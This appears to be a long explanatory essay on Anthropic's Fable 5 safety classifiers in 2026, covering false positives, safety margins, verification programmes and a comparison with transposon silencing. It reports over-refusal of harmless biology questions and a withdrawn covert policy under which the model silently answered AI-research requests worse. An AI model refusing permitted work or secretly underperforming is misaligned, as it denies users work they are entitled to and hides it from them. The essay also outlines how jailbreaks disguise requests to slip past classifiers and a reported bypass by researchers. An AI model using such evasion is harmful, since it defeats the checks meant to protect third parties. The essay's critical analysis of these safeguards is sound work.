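Anthropic pictures requests along a line from clearly benign through dual-use to clearly harmful. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets the classifier's boundary on the benign side of the point where dual-use content begins, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests between the boundary and that point.

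The margin is there partly because some harmful requests look milder than they are. It also helps against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to stop everything that would score 70 or more if the user described it honestly. An attacker who can lower a request's score by 20 points by disguising it could get past a threshold of 70 but would often fail against one of 50. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70.

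These numbers are invented, but they show why a margin can make sense even for a good classifier. The simplest form of detection theory assumes that harmful items are fixed. But attackers change their requests in response to the filter, so a developer who sets the threshold using undisguised examples will catch fewer harmful requests than expected.

Anthropic has described the boundary in most detail for computer security. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

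| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
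| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can look exactly like an attacker's, and Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. Reading the request more accurately would not reveal either. Anthropic therefore blocks requests in this category intentionally and does not count these blocks as false positives, though a penetration tester might.

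### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers.

For some time, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It gave two reasons for blocking much more with Fable 5. Well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research without mentioning weapons, and the new models could do more real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained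 them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The company therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

This figure is a poor measure of how biologists fared because it averages over all users, many of whom use the model for programming or office work. If biology came up in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, nearly all of those sessions could have triggered a fallback without raising the average above Anthropic's figure.

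Besides "What is protein?", the classifiers flagged a request from Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking for a plan to rewrite salmon in a different programming language. The safeguards immediately stepped in and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs, mostly with Opus models. Translating software is a programming task, but a description of salmon would naturally contain many genomics terms, which may trigger a classifier tuned to stop nearly all biology.

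In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Such accounts show what kinds of request the classifiers caught, but not how often, because people rarely write about the requests that went through.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Users received a notice when a biology request triggered a fallback, but Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave them no notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When the system detected such a request, Fable 5 would answer less effectively without the user knowing.

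Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and defended it as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. A hidden limit is also harder to evade than a visible one, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would also get worse help with the AI part of their work.

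On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

The small share of traffic was not a good defence. A user who sees a false alarm can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, and complaints help the developer find mistakes. If the false alarm is hidden, the user gets a poor answer and may assume it is the best the model can do. A programmer might then build on faulty advice. Hidden errors are also harder for the developer to count because nobody reports them.

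### A stricter security classifier

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new security classifier.

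Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so readers can't weigh it against the improvement in blocking. The 99 percent figure covers a single technique that the company had specifically trained the classifier to catch, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests of other kinds get through.

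Anthropic said the technique had exposed little that was dangerous. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the company described the case as a minor intrusion into the safety margin. If so, the new classifier inconvenienced many programmers to prevent a small harm. The change is easier to justify as a precaution against more serious variants of the technique, or as a condition for restoring access to the model. But it meant that ordinary programmers were getting more false positives three weeks after Anthropic had promised to reduce them.

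### The August retraining

In biology, by contrast, the company set out to make the classifier flag fewer harmless requests. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic announced on August 7 that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its tests.

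The update was meant to let through questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85 percent fall in fallbacks is a large improvement for users, but it does not measure the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless biology requests that the classifier blocks. Suppose the classifier blocked 1,000 requests a day before the update, 990 of them harmless, and 150 a day after it. If those 150 include all ten harmful requests, the other 140 blocks are still mistakes.

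The 85 percent fall could also have occurred even if the classifier had begun to miss more harmful requests. In the example, the fall could be the same if the classifier now missed five of the ten harmful requests. Anthropic says the new version "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, but the announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change.

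The number of fallbacks also depends on what people ask. Biologists who had given up on Fable 5 by August no longer added to the count. And because Anthropic intends to block dual-use research, the classifiers could block most of a virologist's questions in a day even if the company's false positive rate were zero.

### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Fable 5.1, which was available by early September, kept the same arrangement, with biology requests falling back to Opus 5. On its help page, Anthropic told users of both Fable models to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks. It also said there that it charges for some requests blocked before the model produces any output. These are requests about biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest. The company evidently measures these rates by subject, but they are not on the page.

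On September 22, Anthropic extended the broad biology filter to the Opus line, whose models had until then been the fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In computer security, Anthropic temporarily gave the model a wider safety margin while the company worked on the classifiers' false positives.

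Constantinides and Quick ran into the change within days. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), they report asking several models to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA so that they can sequence the microbes that remain. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

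| Model | Quick's grade for the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (highest effort setting) | 85 percent | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (highest effort setting) | 85 percent | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 percent | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 |

This was one question, graded by the person who wrote it, which isn't enough to rank the models. It does show that blocking a harmless question may only send the user to another developer. Constantinides and Quick also complain that the filters are erratic. An Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a run of *k* letters in a DNA sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

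### Measuring both kinds of error

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published the nearest thing to a pair of error rates for these safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's set of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists wrote them by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public. The other 144 cover harmless biology, including safe questions about alarming subjects, and a model should always answer them.

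Youden's *J*, a measure that *RefusalBench* (2026) uses in a separate test of 19 models on biology research prompts, combines the two scores:

*J* = share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1

A perfect system scores 1, and one that refuses at random scores 0.

SecureBio now repeats its test on released models to see how their safeguards change. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October and early November. For comparison, the table also includes scores for another developer's model, taken from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

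| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99 percent | 37.3 percent | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99 percent | 56.7 percent | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5 percent | 97 to 99 percent | About 0.86 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80 percent | 97 to 99 percent | About 0.78 |
| Beam | 64.6 percent | 97.2 percent | 0.62 |

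On October 29, almost three months after the August update, a model with Fable 5's biology safeguards still failed to answer more than 60 percent of the harmless prompts. A week later, the figure was about 43 percent. Many of the prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience, though they are more relevant to a microbiologist.

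Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests, which seems to contradict this. But most of the blocks probably come from the classifiers, not from the model's own training. SecureBio traced the November change to blocks by the surrounding system.

The improvement also seems to come from more than a higher threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to answer 57 percent of the harmless prompts would have cut refusals of harmful ones from 99 to about 97 percent, but SecureBio found that these refusals barely changed. However, two percentage points is only about eight or nine prompts, so this is weak evidence that the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

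xAI's Grok 4.7 changed in the opposite direction. It refused fewer hazardous prompts in November than in October and answered slightly more harmless ones, as expected from a higher threshold. SecureBio traced this change, too, to the system around the model.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a more encouraging case. The SecureBio team tested it twice while preparing their paper, and the share of hazardous prompts it refused rose from 46 to 74 percent. In the first test, all the refusals came from the model itself. In the second, a classifier made nearly all of them, which suggests that Google had added one or made an existing one stricter. Scores on the harmless prompts held steady, so the extra blocking brought no visible increase in false alarms.

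Opus 5.5 has the lowest *J* in the table but the best record on hazardous prompts. Youden's *J* weights both errors equally, so someone who shares Anthropic's view of misses in biology might still prefer Opus 5.5 to Grok 4.7. The scores alone can't determine which model is preferable. They also don't measure how the models handle determined attackers, because the prompts are direct questions and not attempts to defeat a classifier.

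### Was it right to launch with a broad filter?

Anthropic mainly argues that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority of users who never ask about biology. A broad filter allowed the company to release the model and improve the classifier afterwards. Blocked users still got an answer from a capable model. Anthropic could correct a false alarm from June in August, but it could not have undone the harm if the model had helped someone make a biological weapon. The company also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, so the release gave it data to improve the filter.

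In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

Biologists can reply that they bear the burden of everyone else's early access. Anthropic says AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, yet its best public model was least useful in those fields. The argument about delay was also much stronger in June than it is now. Six months after launch, many professional biologists still can't use Fable for their main work without Anthropic's approval.

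Another objection is that the filter protects the public only if blocked users can't get the same help elsewhere. For the saponin question, they could get it for a few cents. Anthropic would reply that the danger comes from tasks only its strongest models can do, and it did find in testing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else. That is a good reason to block those tasks but not questions that older and open models answer well, although a classifier may not be able to separate the two reliably.

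The same objection is stronger in computer security. Anthropic notes the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities. The company therefore tries to block only the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. But its safety margin still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests. Attackers can switch to models with weaker safeguards, while a defender whose employer permits only approved tools may have no alternative.

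On balance, the case for a broad launch is convincing for the first few weeks. After that, it depends on how fast the filter improves. The August and November changes show that Anthropic could let through many more harmless requests without obviously weakening the protection. This supports the company's plan to refine the classifiers after release, but it also suggests that much of the early blocking did little for safety.

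### The complaint about Fable 5.2

Anthropic published the model card for Fable 5.2 on November 9 and said it had continued to reduce the classifiers' false positives since Fable 5.1. The argument over hidden limits resumed later that month. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reports complaints that Claude models were working against their users, particularly in machine learning research. One developer, Pietro Schirano, had written a tool that sent such work to other companies' models.

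An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. This differs from the safeguard that Anthropic withdrew in June, because no classifier decides to weaken a particular answer. The effect on the user may be similar, since a model that lacks a skill gives a poor answer without any notice or fallback. The user can't easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate limit, excessive caution or an ordinary mistake, and the complaints alone don't show which it was.

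### Verified access

The words of a request may not reveal who is asking, so developers have begun to check who the user is. This resembles the way CSR-1 may license a worm's own genes. Marshall and colleagues recommend such a system for biology, in which everyone would get answers about ordinary biology, verified researchers could also ask about dual-use methods, and the most dangerous information would stay closed to nearly all users.

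Anthropic's version, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. In September, IntuitionLabs described it as invitation-only and limited to researchers Anthropic had vetted. Students, independent researchers and small companies without an invitation would have to use the ordinary models, even if their work was harmless.

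A separate subscription plan for scientists has clearer eligibility rules. Anthropic requires the applicant to lead a research group, or hold an equivalent post, at an academic or nonprofit institution, which excludes commercial laboratories. A verified leader can add other members of the laboratory.

For computer security work, Anthropic gives access to Mythos 5 to selected organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Others with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on Opus models but not on Fable.

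OpenAI introduced a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At launch, individuals could apply by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed the most permissive models had to apply to a smaller, invitation-only programme. Because individuals can apply, the scheme can reach security researchers who work alone, whom partnerships with large organisations tend to miss. It still leaves out people who can't prove their identity or prefer not to, including some who research vulnerabilities under a pseudonym.

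Verification also creates a new way to miss harmful requests. An approved user may have bad intentions, or may lose control of an account to someone who does. The people Anthropic reported blocking in September were scientists who might well have had the credentials needed for verification. A developer therefore can't simply switch off the filters for verified users. Marshall and colleagues would require additional vetting even for biosecurity specialists who want to test a model on the most dangerous subjects.

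## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

### Earlier borrowings from immunity

Computer scientists began borrowing from the immune system in the 1990s and soon had to deal with false alarms. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a method that copies the way the body selects T cells, which recognise foreign proteins. The body makes these cells' receptors largely at random, then destroys the cells whose receptors bind its own proteins. Forrest and colleagues split a file into short strings, generated random strings of the same length, and discarded every random string that matched part of the file. The remaining strings served as detectors, since a later match with the file meant that it had changed.

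The method needs no record of known viruses, and it worked well on small files that rarely change. When a simple virus infected a program of 655 strings, ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. But avoiding false alarms takes a lot of computation, because a candidate survives only if it matches none of the protected strings:

candidates needed = detectors wanted ÷ (1 − *P*)^*N*

When two random strings had a 5 percent chance of matching, producing 46 detectors took an average of 69 candidates for eight protected strings and about 35,000 for 128. A stricter matching rule lowers the chance of a match, so more candidates survive, but each detector then catches fewer changes and the system needs more detectors.

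Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, tested negative selection on real network traffic and found a severe scaling problem. They recommended using it only to remove bad detectors. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, concluded that engineers had copied the immune system too naively and that negative selection does not suit network intrusion detection.

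Other borrowings from biology did better. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues describe a 1996 system that learned a computer's normal behaviour and reacted to unfamiliar patterns. A successor from 2000 reduced false alarms by imitating the second signal that T cells need before they attack. Schrom and colleagues think the approach is worth revisiting but acknowledge that these successes are decades old. In *Learning from the Immune System*, a retrospective on the 1994 paper, Somayaji calls that paper foundational partly because it shows how much work remains.

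In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) compared false alarms to autoimmune responses and warned that engineers who imitate biology may import assumptions that don't fit. An immune system only has to keep the organism alive, whereas computer security must also protect secrets and hold people accountable. The same caution applies to comparing transposon silencing with AI filters, since natural selection does not require a genome to treat its genes fairly or explain its mistakes.

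Nobody seems to have published a comparison between transposon silencing and AI safety filters. You On AI Field Guide's *Transposable Elements* compares transposons with self-modifying AI systems rather than safety filters. The nearest precedent is *Biological models of security for virus propagation in computer networks* (December 2004), in which Goel and Bush suggested RNA interference, or silencing by small RNAs, as a model for network security. A network would carry defensive code that could switch off dangerous code. Goel and Bush expected it to switch off some legitimate code by accident, and proposed surrogate code to take over the lost function.

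Fable 5's fallback to an Opus model works much like this surrogate code. Flies have an accidental version of it, because a fly with *Doc* on only one copy of the chromosome still has a working *Mps1* gene on the other. Goel and Bush only sketched the idea of surrogate code and did not test whether silencing code this way would make a network safer.

### Comparing the likenesses

Five likenesses between genomes and AI filters seem strong enough to examine. Most of them hold for the outcome but not for the mechanism.

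| In a genome | In an AI system | What matches |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing affects genes that share a feature with transposons | Filters block requests that share wording with harmful ones | Part of the mechanism |
| Silencing spreads into the DNA beside a transposon | Refusal extends to related topics | Outcome only |
| Selection may favour sensitivity during an invasion and accuracy afterwards | A developer launches a broad filter and refines it | Outcome only, if the hypothesis is right |
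| CSR-1 protects some active genes | Verified users get looser filters | Outcome only |
| Heterochromatin supports production of IBM1, which removes silencing marks | Reports of false positives lead to retraining | The general principle of feedback |

The two mechanisms are most alike when they rely on a cue that usually accompanies harm. HUSH silences long transcribed DNA without introns, so it also affects some host genes that lack them. Refusal training can leave a model reacting to a word such as "kill" even in a harmless request. Li, Yu and colleagues (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, 2026) found a similar problem in models trained to resist prompt attacks, instructions planted in a request or document to override the developer's own. The models blocked most attacks, but they had learned narrow patterns in the training data instead of recognising harmful intent,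 and they also rejected safe inputs. Their accuracy fell by as much as 40 percent on material unlike the training data.

Some mistakes on both sides have causes other than shared cues. Wang and colleagues suspect that some fly proteins repress host genes by binding the genes' RNA without a matching piRNA, and AI filters have no obvious counterpart. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites earlier research that attributes over-refusal to ambiguous requests as well as alarming words. Whether such a request is harmful can depend on who makes it, and genes have no comparable ambiguity.

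The spread of silencing and the refusal of related topics have different causes. *Mps1* was silenced only because it was next to *Doc*. A model that refuses to explain how to stop a Python process is reacting to the question's content, and it may refuse even if nobody has asked it anything harmful. Moving the gene away from *Doc* would prevent the silencing, but the programmer has to reword the question to get an answer.

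AI systems have a closer counterpart to the spread of silencing from a transposon to a neighbouring gene. A flagged message that stays in a Fable 5 conversation can keep triggering fallbacks after the user has moved on to harmless questions.

Broad suppression and refinement come in a different order in the two systems. Anthropic blocked biology broadly as a precaution, whereas flies, under the trap model, silence a new transposon only after it has spread. Under the genomic auto-immunity hypothesis, selection would later favour accuracy, but that change would take many generations. Worms are more like Fable 5 at launch, because their germ cells tend to silence any unfamiliar gene, even a harmless one.

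Licensing also works differently for genes and for users. CSR-1 protects particular gene sequences by binding small RNAs that match them. A verification programme approves a person, who can then ask many different questions. The harmless uses that Anthropic wrote into its classifier's rules in August are closer to CSR-1's small RNAs, because they describe content.

Both kinds of licence favour what is already established. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The institutions must have service agreements with the company, which also considers safeguards such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist without such an institution may have harmless work blocked, much as a worm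 may silence a harmless foreign gene.

Worms also have an easier task than safety filters because their genes hardly change during their lives, so a record of the active ones stays useful. Forrest and colleagues note that their method suits data that stay fairly stable, which describes a genome much better than the requests people send to a chatbot. People keep thinking of new harmless questions, so no list of them can be complete.

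The methylated intron in *IBM1* automatically adjusts the plant's supply of the enzyme through feedback, but a safety filter relies on users to report false alarms and on people at the company to decide whether to retrain it.

User reports also reveal only the harmless requests that were blocked, since people who get dangerous help have no reason to complain. Anthropic therefore needs another way to learn what its filters miss, and has started a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's security safeguards. Feedback can mislead in both systems, because the plant relies on methylation in a single intron and a developer hears little from users who have given up on the model.

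### Who bears each error

A silenced gene and an active transposon both leave the same organism with fewer offspring, so natural selection can balance one harm against the other. With AI filters, a developer chooses the threshold, but users bear most of the harm when harmless content is blocked, and third parties may bear the harm when dangerous content gets through.

False alarms can also affect people who never use the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts. The public then knows less about how capable the model is.

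This separation can distort the threshold. In the decision rule, the threshold is *F* ÷ *M*, the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose a developer considers only the harm that comes back to it, which is a share *a* of the harm from false alarms and a share *b* of the harm from misses. Its threshold will then be:

(*a* × *F*) ÷ (*b* × *M*)

If *a* is 10 percent and *b* is 1 percent, the threshold is ten times too high and the filter lets too much through. Swapping the two shares makes the threshold ten times too low, so the filter blocks too much. A developer that cares about other people's losses will set the threshold closer to the right value, but outsiders can't easily check this.

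The events of June show that *b* can rise suddenly. A bypass that Anthropic considered minor led to Fable 5's suspension. In one case the bypass had produced code that exploited a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its smaller Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The threat of another suspension still gave the company a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

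Schrom and colleagues argue that biological and computer defences have more similar goals than they appear to, because a security system that gets in its users' way loses users, much as a poorly adapted organism leaves few descendants. The argument is reasonable for false alarms, but the victims of a biological attack may never have been the developer's customers, so competition for users puts little pressure on the developer to prevent misses.

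In the simulated populations, recombination passed many of the extra transposons from individuals with weak silencing to others. In sexually reproducing species, some of the harm when silencing misses a transposon therefore falls on other individuals, as it does when an AI filter misses harmful content.

In the same simulations, collateral damage helped to contain transposons because individuals that carried many of them left fewer descendants. False alarms from an AI filter, by contrast, mainly affect people doing legitimate work and do not remove attackers. Collateral damage can therefore benefit a host population, but this gives developers no reason to tolerate false alarms.

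### Copying, intent and adaptation

A transposon that escapes silencing can make more copies of itself, but a harmful request that gets past a filter does not produce more requests. Copying also gives cells something to detect. *Cells Sense Abnormal RNA Patterns to Silence Jumping Genes* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that yeast responds to invasive DNA that produces enough RNA. A filter that checks a single request has no repetition to detect, although a developer can look for patterns across an account.

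A jailbreak is a better counterpart to a transposon than a request is, because people can copy a technique that works. Somayaji and colleagues made this point about hackers who trade attack scripts, since one success can quickly lead to thousands of compromised machines. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It takes into account how many kinds of task a technique unlocks, how easily others could obtain it, what the attacker gains and how much effort an attack takes. When a miss reveals a reusable technique, the harm *M* in the decision rule should include the harm from every later use until the developer fixes the problem.

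Jailbreaks spread easily when every user faces the same filter. Forrest and colleagues gave each protected site its own random detectors, so that getting past one set would not defeat the others. If each set misses a particular change 26 percent of the time, five independent sets will all miss it about once in 800 cases. Fly strains also differ in the source of their immunity to *Tirant*. AI developers could vary their classifiers too, but classifiers trained on similar data would probably share many weaknesses, and users would find the differences between them confusing.

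HUSH responds to missing introns, which are a physical trace of how retrotransposons copy themselves, but a dual-use question carries no such trace of its author's purpose. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to isolate those components could come from a drug developer or a poisoner. If both write the same words, more training won't help a classifier tell them apart.

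Attackers also adapt on purpose, whereas transposons change through random mutation and selection keeps the changes that help them spread. An attacker can read a developer's announcements, notice which requests fail and plan the next attempt. Forrest and colleagues recognised that someone could defeat their detectors by building a virus entirely from pieces of the protected file. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some details of their filters secret, but secrecy makes it harder for legitimate users to understand why the system blocked them, a conflict that genomes do not face.

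Attackers' aims also differ. A transposon that kills or sterilises its host usually loses its chance of being inherited, so selection limits how destructive a successful transposon can be. Schrom and colleagues point out that cyberattackers may want to steal money, cause a system to fail or even bring down a government. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus does not need the victims to survive. The worst request that an AI filter fails to block can therefore do much more harm than the biological comparison suggests, which supports a lower threshold for blocking in the most dangerous subjects.

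False alarms usually last longer in biology than in AI filters. Worms can keep a gene silent for many generations after they have lost the piRNAs that started the silencing. A refusal normally affects only one request, and the user can reword it or try another model. Each false alarm from a filter therefore does less harm, which justifies a somewhat more cautious filter. Some blocks last longer, for example when a developer restricts an account. A new model trained on an older one's replies could also learn to refuse the same requests.

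### Transposon sequences that became useful

Sundaram and Wysocka report that fewer than 1 percent of human transposons can still move, but hosts have put some transposon sequences to use. In a survey of 26 proteins that control genes in human and mouse cells, an average of 20 percent of the proteins' DNA binding sites were in transposons. Mammals also use syncytin, a protein from an ancient retrovirus, to build the placenta.

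Experiments that switch transposons off give stronger evidence that the host needs a sequence than binding alone does. Switching off LTR5HS, a family found only in apes, changed the activity of nearly 300 human genes. In a similar experiment in mice, only a minority of the elements had a detectable effect, though the method was less powerful.

Cosby, Chang and Feschotte (2019) argue in *Host–transposon interactions* that evading host defences does not fully explain the success of transposons. Some transposons have evolved to do less harm or even to help the host, which makes it easier for the host to use their sequences later. Koonin and Krupovic describe in *A Movable Defense* how cells have repeatedly adapted transposons to defend against infection. The enzyme that shuffles T cell receptor genes probably descends from a transposon, so the random receptors that inspired Forrest and colleagues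 may have originated with one.

Blumenstiel (2024), in *From the cauldron of conflict*, reviews how organisms also use piRNAs, part of the silencing machinery, to regulate their own genes, as worms do when they switch from making sperm to making eggs.

These cases make it difficult to label a transposon as permanently harmful. A sequence that damages its host now may supply a useful control switch millions of years later, because silencing leaves it in the genome. A developer can use a stored harmful request to train a better classifier, but storing the request does not by itself make it useful to the public. Training the classifier is more like a fly making piRNAs from old transposon fragments than a mammal using syncytin.

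### Does the biology add anything?

The strongest argument against the comparison is that detection theory already explains how to set a filter. An engineer who knows the error rates at each threshold, the base rate and the harm of each error can work out when to block a request without knowing anything about DNA. Engineers also developed two-stage classifiers and identity checks without studying transposons. Genomes have features that most AI requests lack, such as self-copying targets and physical spreading. Immune-inspired security gives another reason for caution, because a method that works in the body failed to scale to real network traffic.

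The strongest argument for the comparison is that it covers two problems that simple detection theory leaves out. The theory scores each item separately and compares the score with a threshold, so it omits damage to a neighbour that was never the target and errors that reinforce one another over time. Genomes have both problems, and biologists have found several protections that work at different stages. For example, introns keep HUSH away from most genes, while IBM1 removes marks that have already reached a gene.

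In normal *Arabidopsis* plants, IBM1 hides errors in transposon silencing by correcting them. An AI product with a low false positive rate might similarly depend on a second classifier or a list of exceptions to correct a poor first classifier. Testing each part separately would reveal this. Engineers already run such tests, but the plant results are a good reason to run them on safety filters that seem to work well.

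Detection theory is enough for choosing a threshold, and adding transposons only makes the explanation longer. The comparison is more useful as a source of ideas about errors that a single false positive rate would not show.

### Predictions that would test the comparison

In flies, silencing marks weaken with distance from a transposon, and in several genomes they stop sooner on the side facing a very active gene. If blocking spreads through a conversation in a similar way, a harmless question should be less likely to trigger the filter the further it comes after a flagged passage. Clearly permitted work between the two should also lower that likelihood more than neutral text of the same length would.

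A tester could place the same harmless question at different distances from a dual-use passage and vary the text in between. The tester would also need control conversations, with a harmless passage in place of the dual-use one, to measure how often the question triggers the filter by itself. If neither the distance nor the text in between changes how often the filter blocks the question, the resemblance to silencing that spreads from a transposon to nearby genes is superficial.

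In plants without IBM1, misplaced marks reached many more genes over three generations. Errors in safety classifiers might spread similarly if each version labels the training data for the next. Harmless topics that one version blocks would probably stay blocked in later versions, and the errors would probably extend to related topics unless an independent check corrected them.

Researchers could train two series of classifiers from the same starting point, adding harmless examples checked by experts to only one series in every round, and test each version on the same prompts. If the filters follow the plant pattern, false alarms should increase steadily around topics that were already blocked, whereas random labelling errors should make them rise on some topics and fall on others. Machine learning researchers might expect some increase without knowing about IBM1, so where the new errors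 occur is a more specific test than whether they increase.

The comparison also suggests an experiment in flies. If evolution refines silencing as Anthropic refined its biology filter, damage to host genes should be greatest soon after a transposon invades and then decline while the transposon remains under control. Researchers could introduce *Tirant* into fly strains that lack it, then track its activity, its copy number and the silencing of host genes over many generations.

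If silencing of both the transposon and the host genes weakens, the threshold has probably moved. If only the damage to host genes declines, and transposon copy number has not fallen, the flies have become better at distinguishing transposons from host genes. A laboratory population may not evolve fast enough to show either result, so the experiment would need large populations and, ideally, wild flies sampled during a natural invasion.
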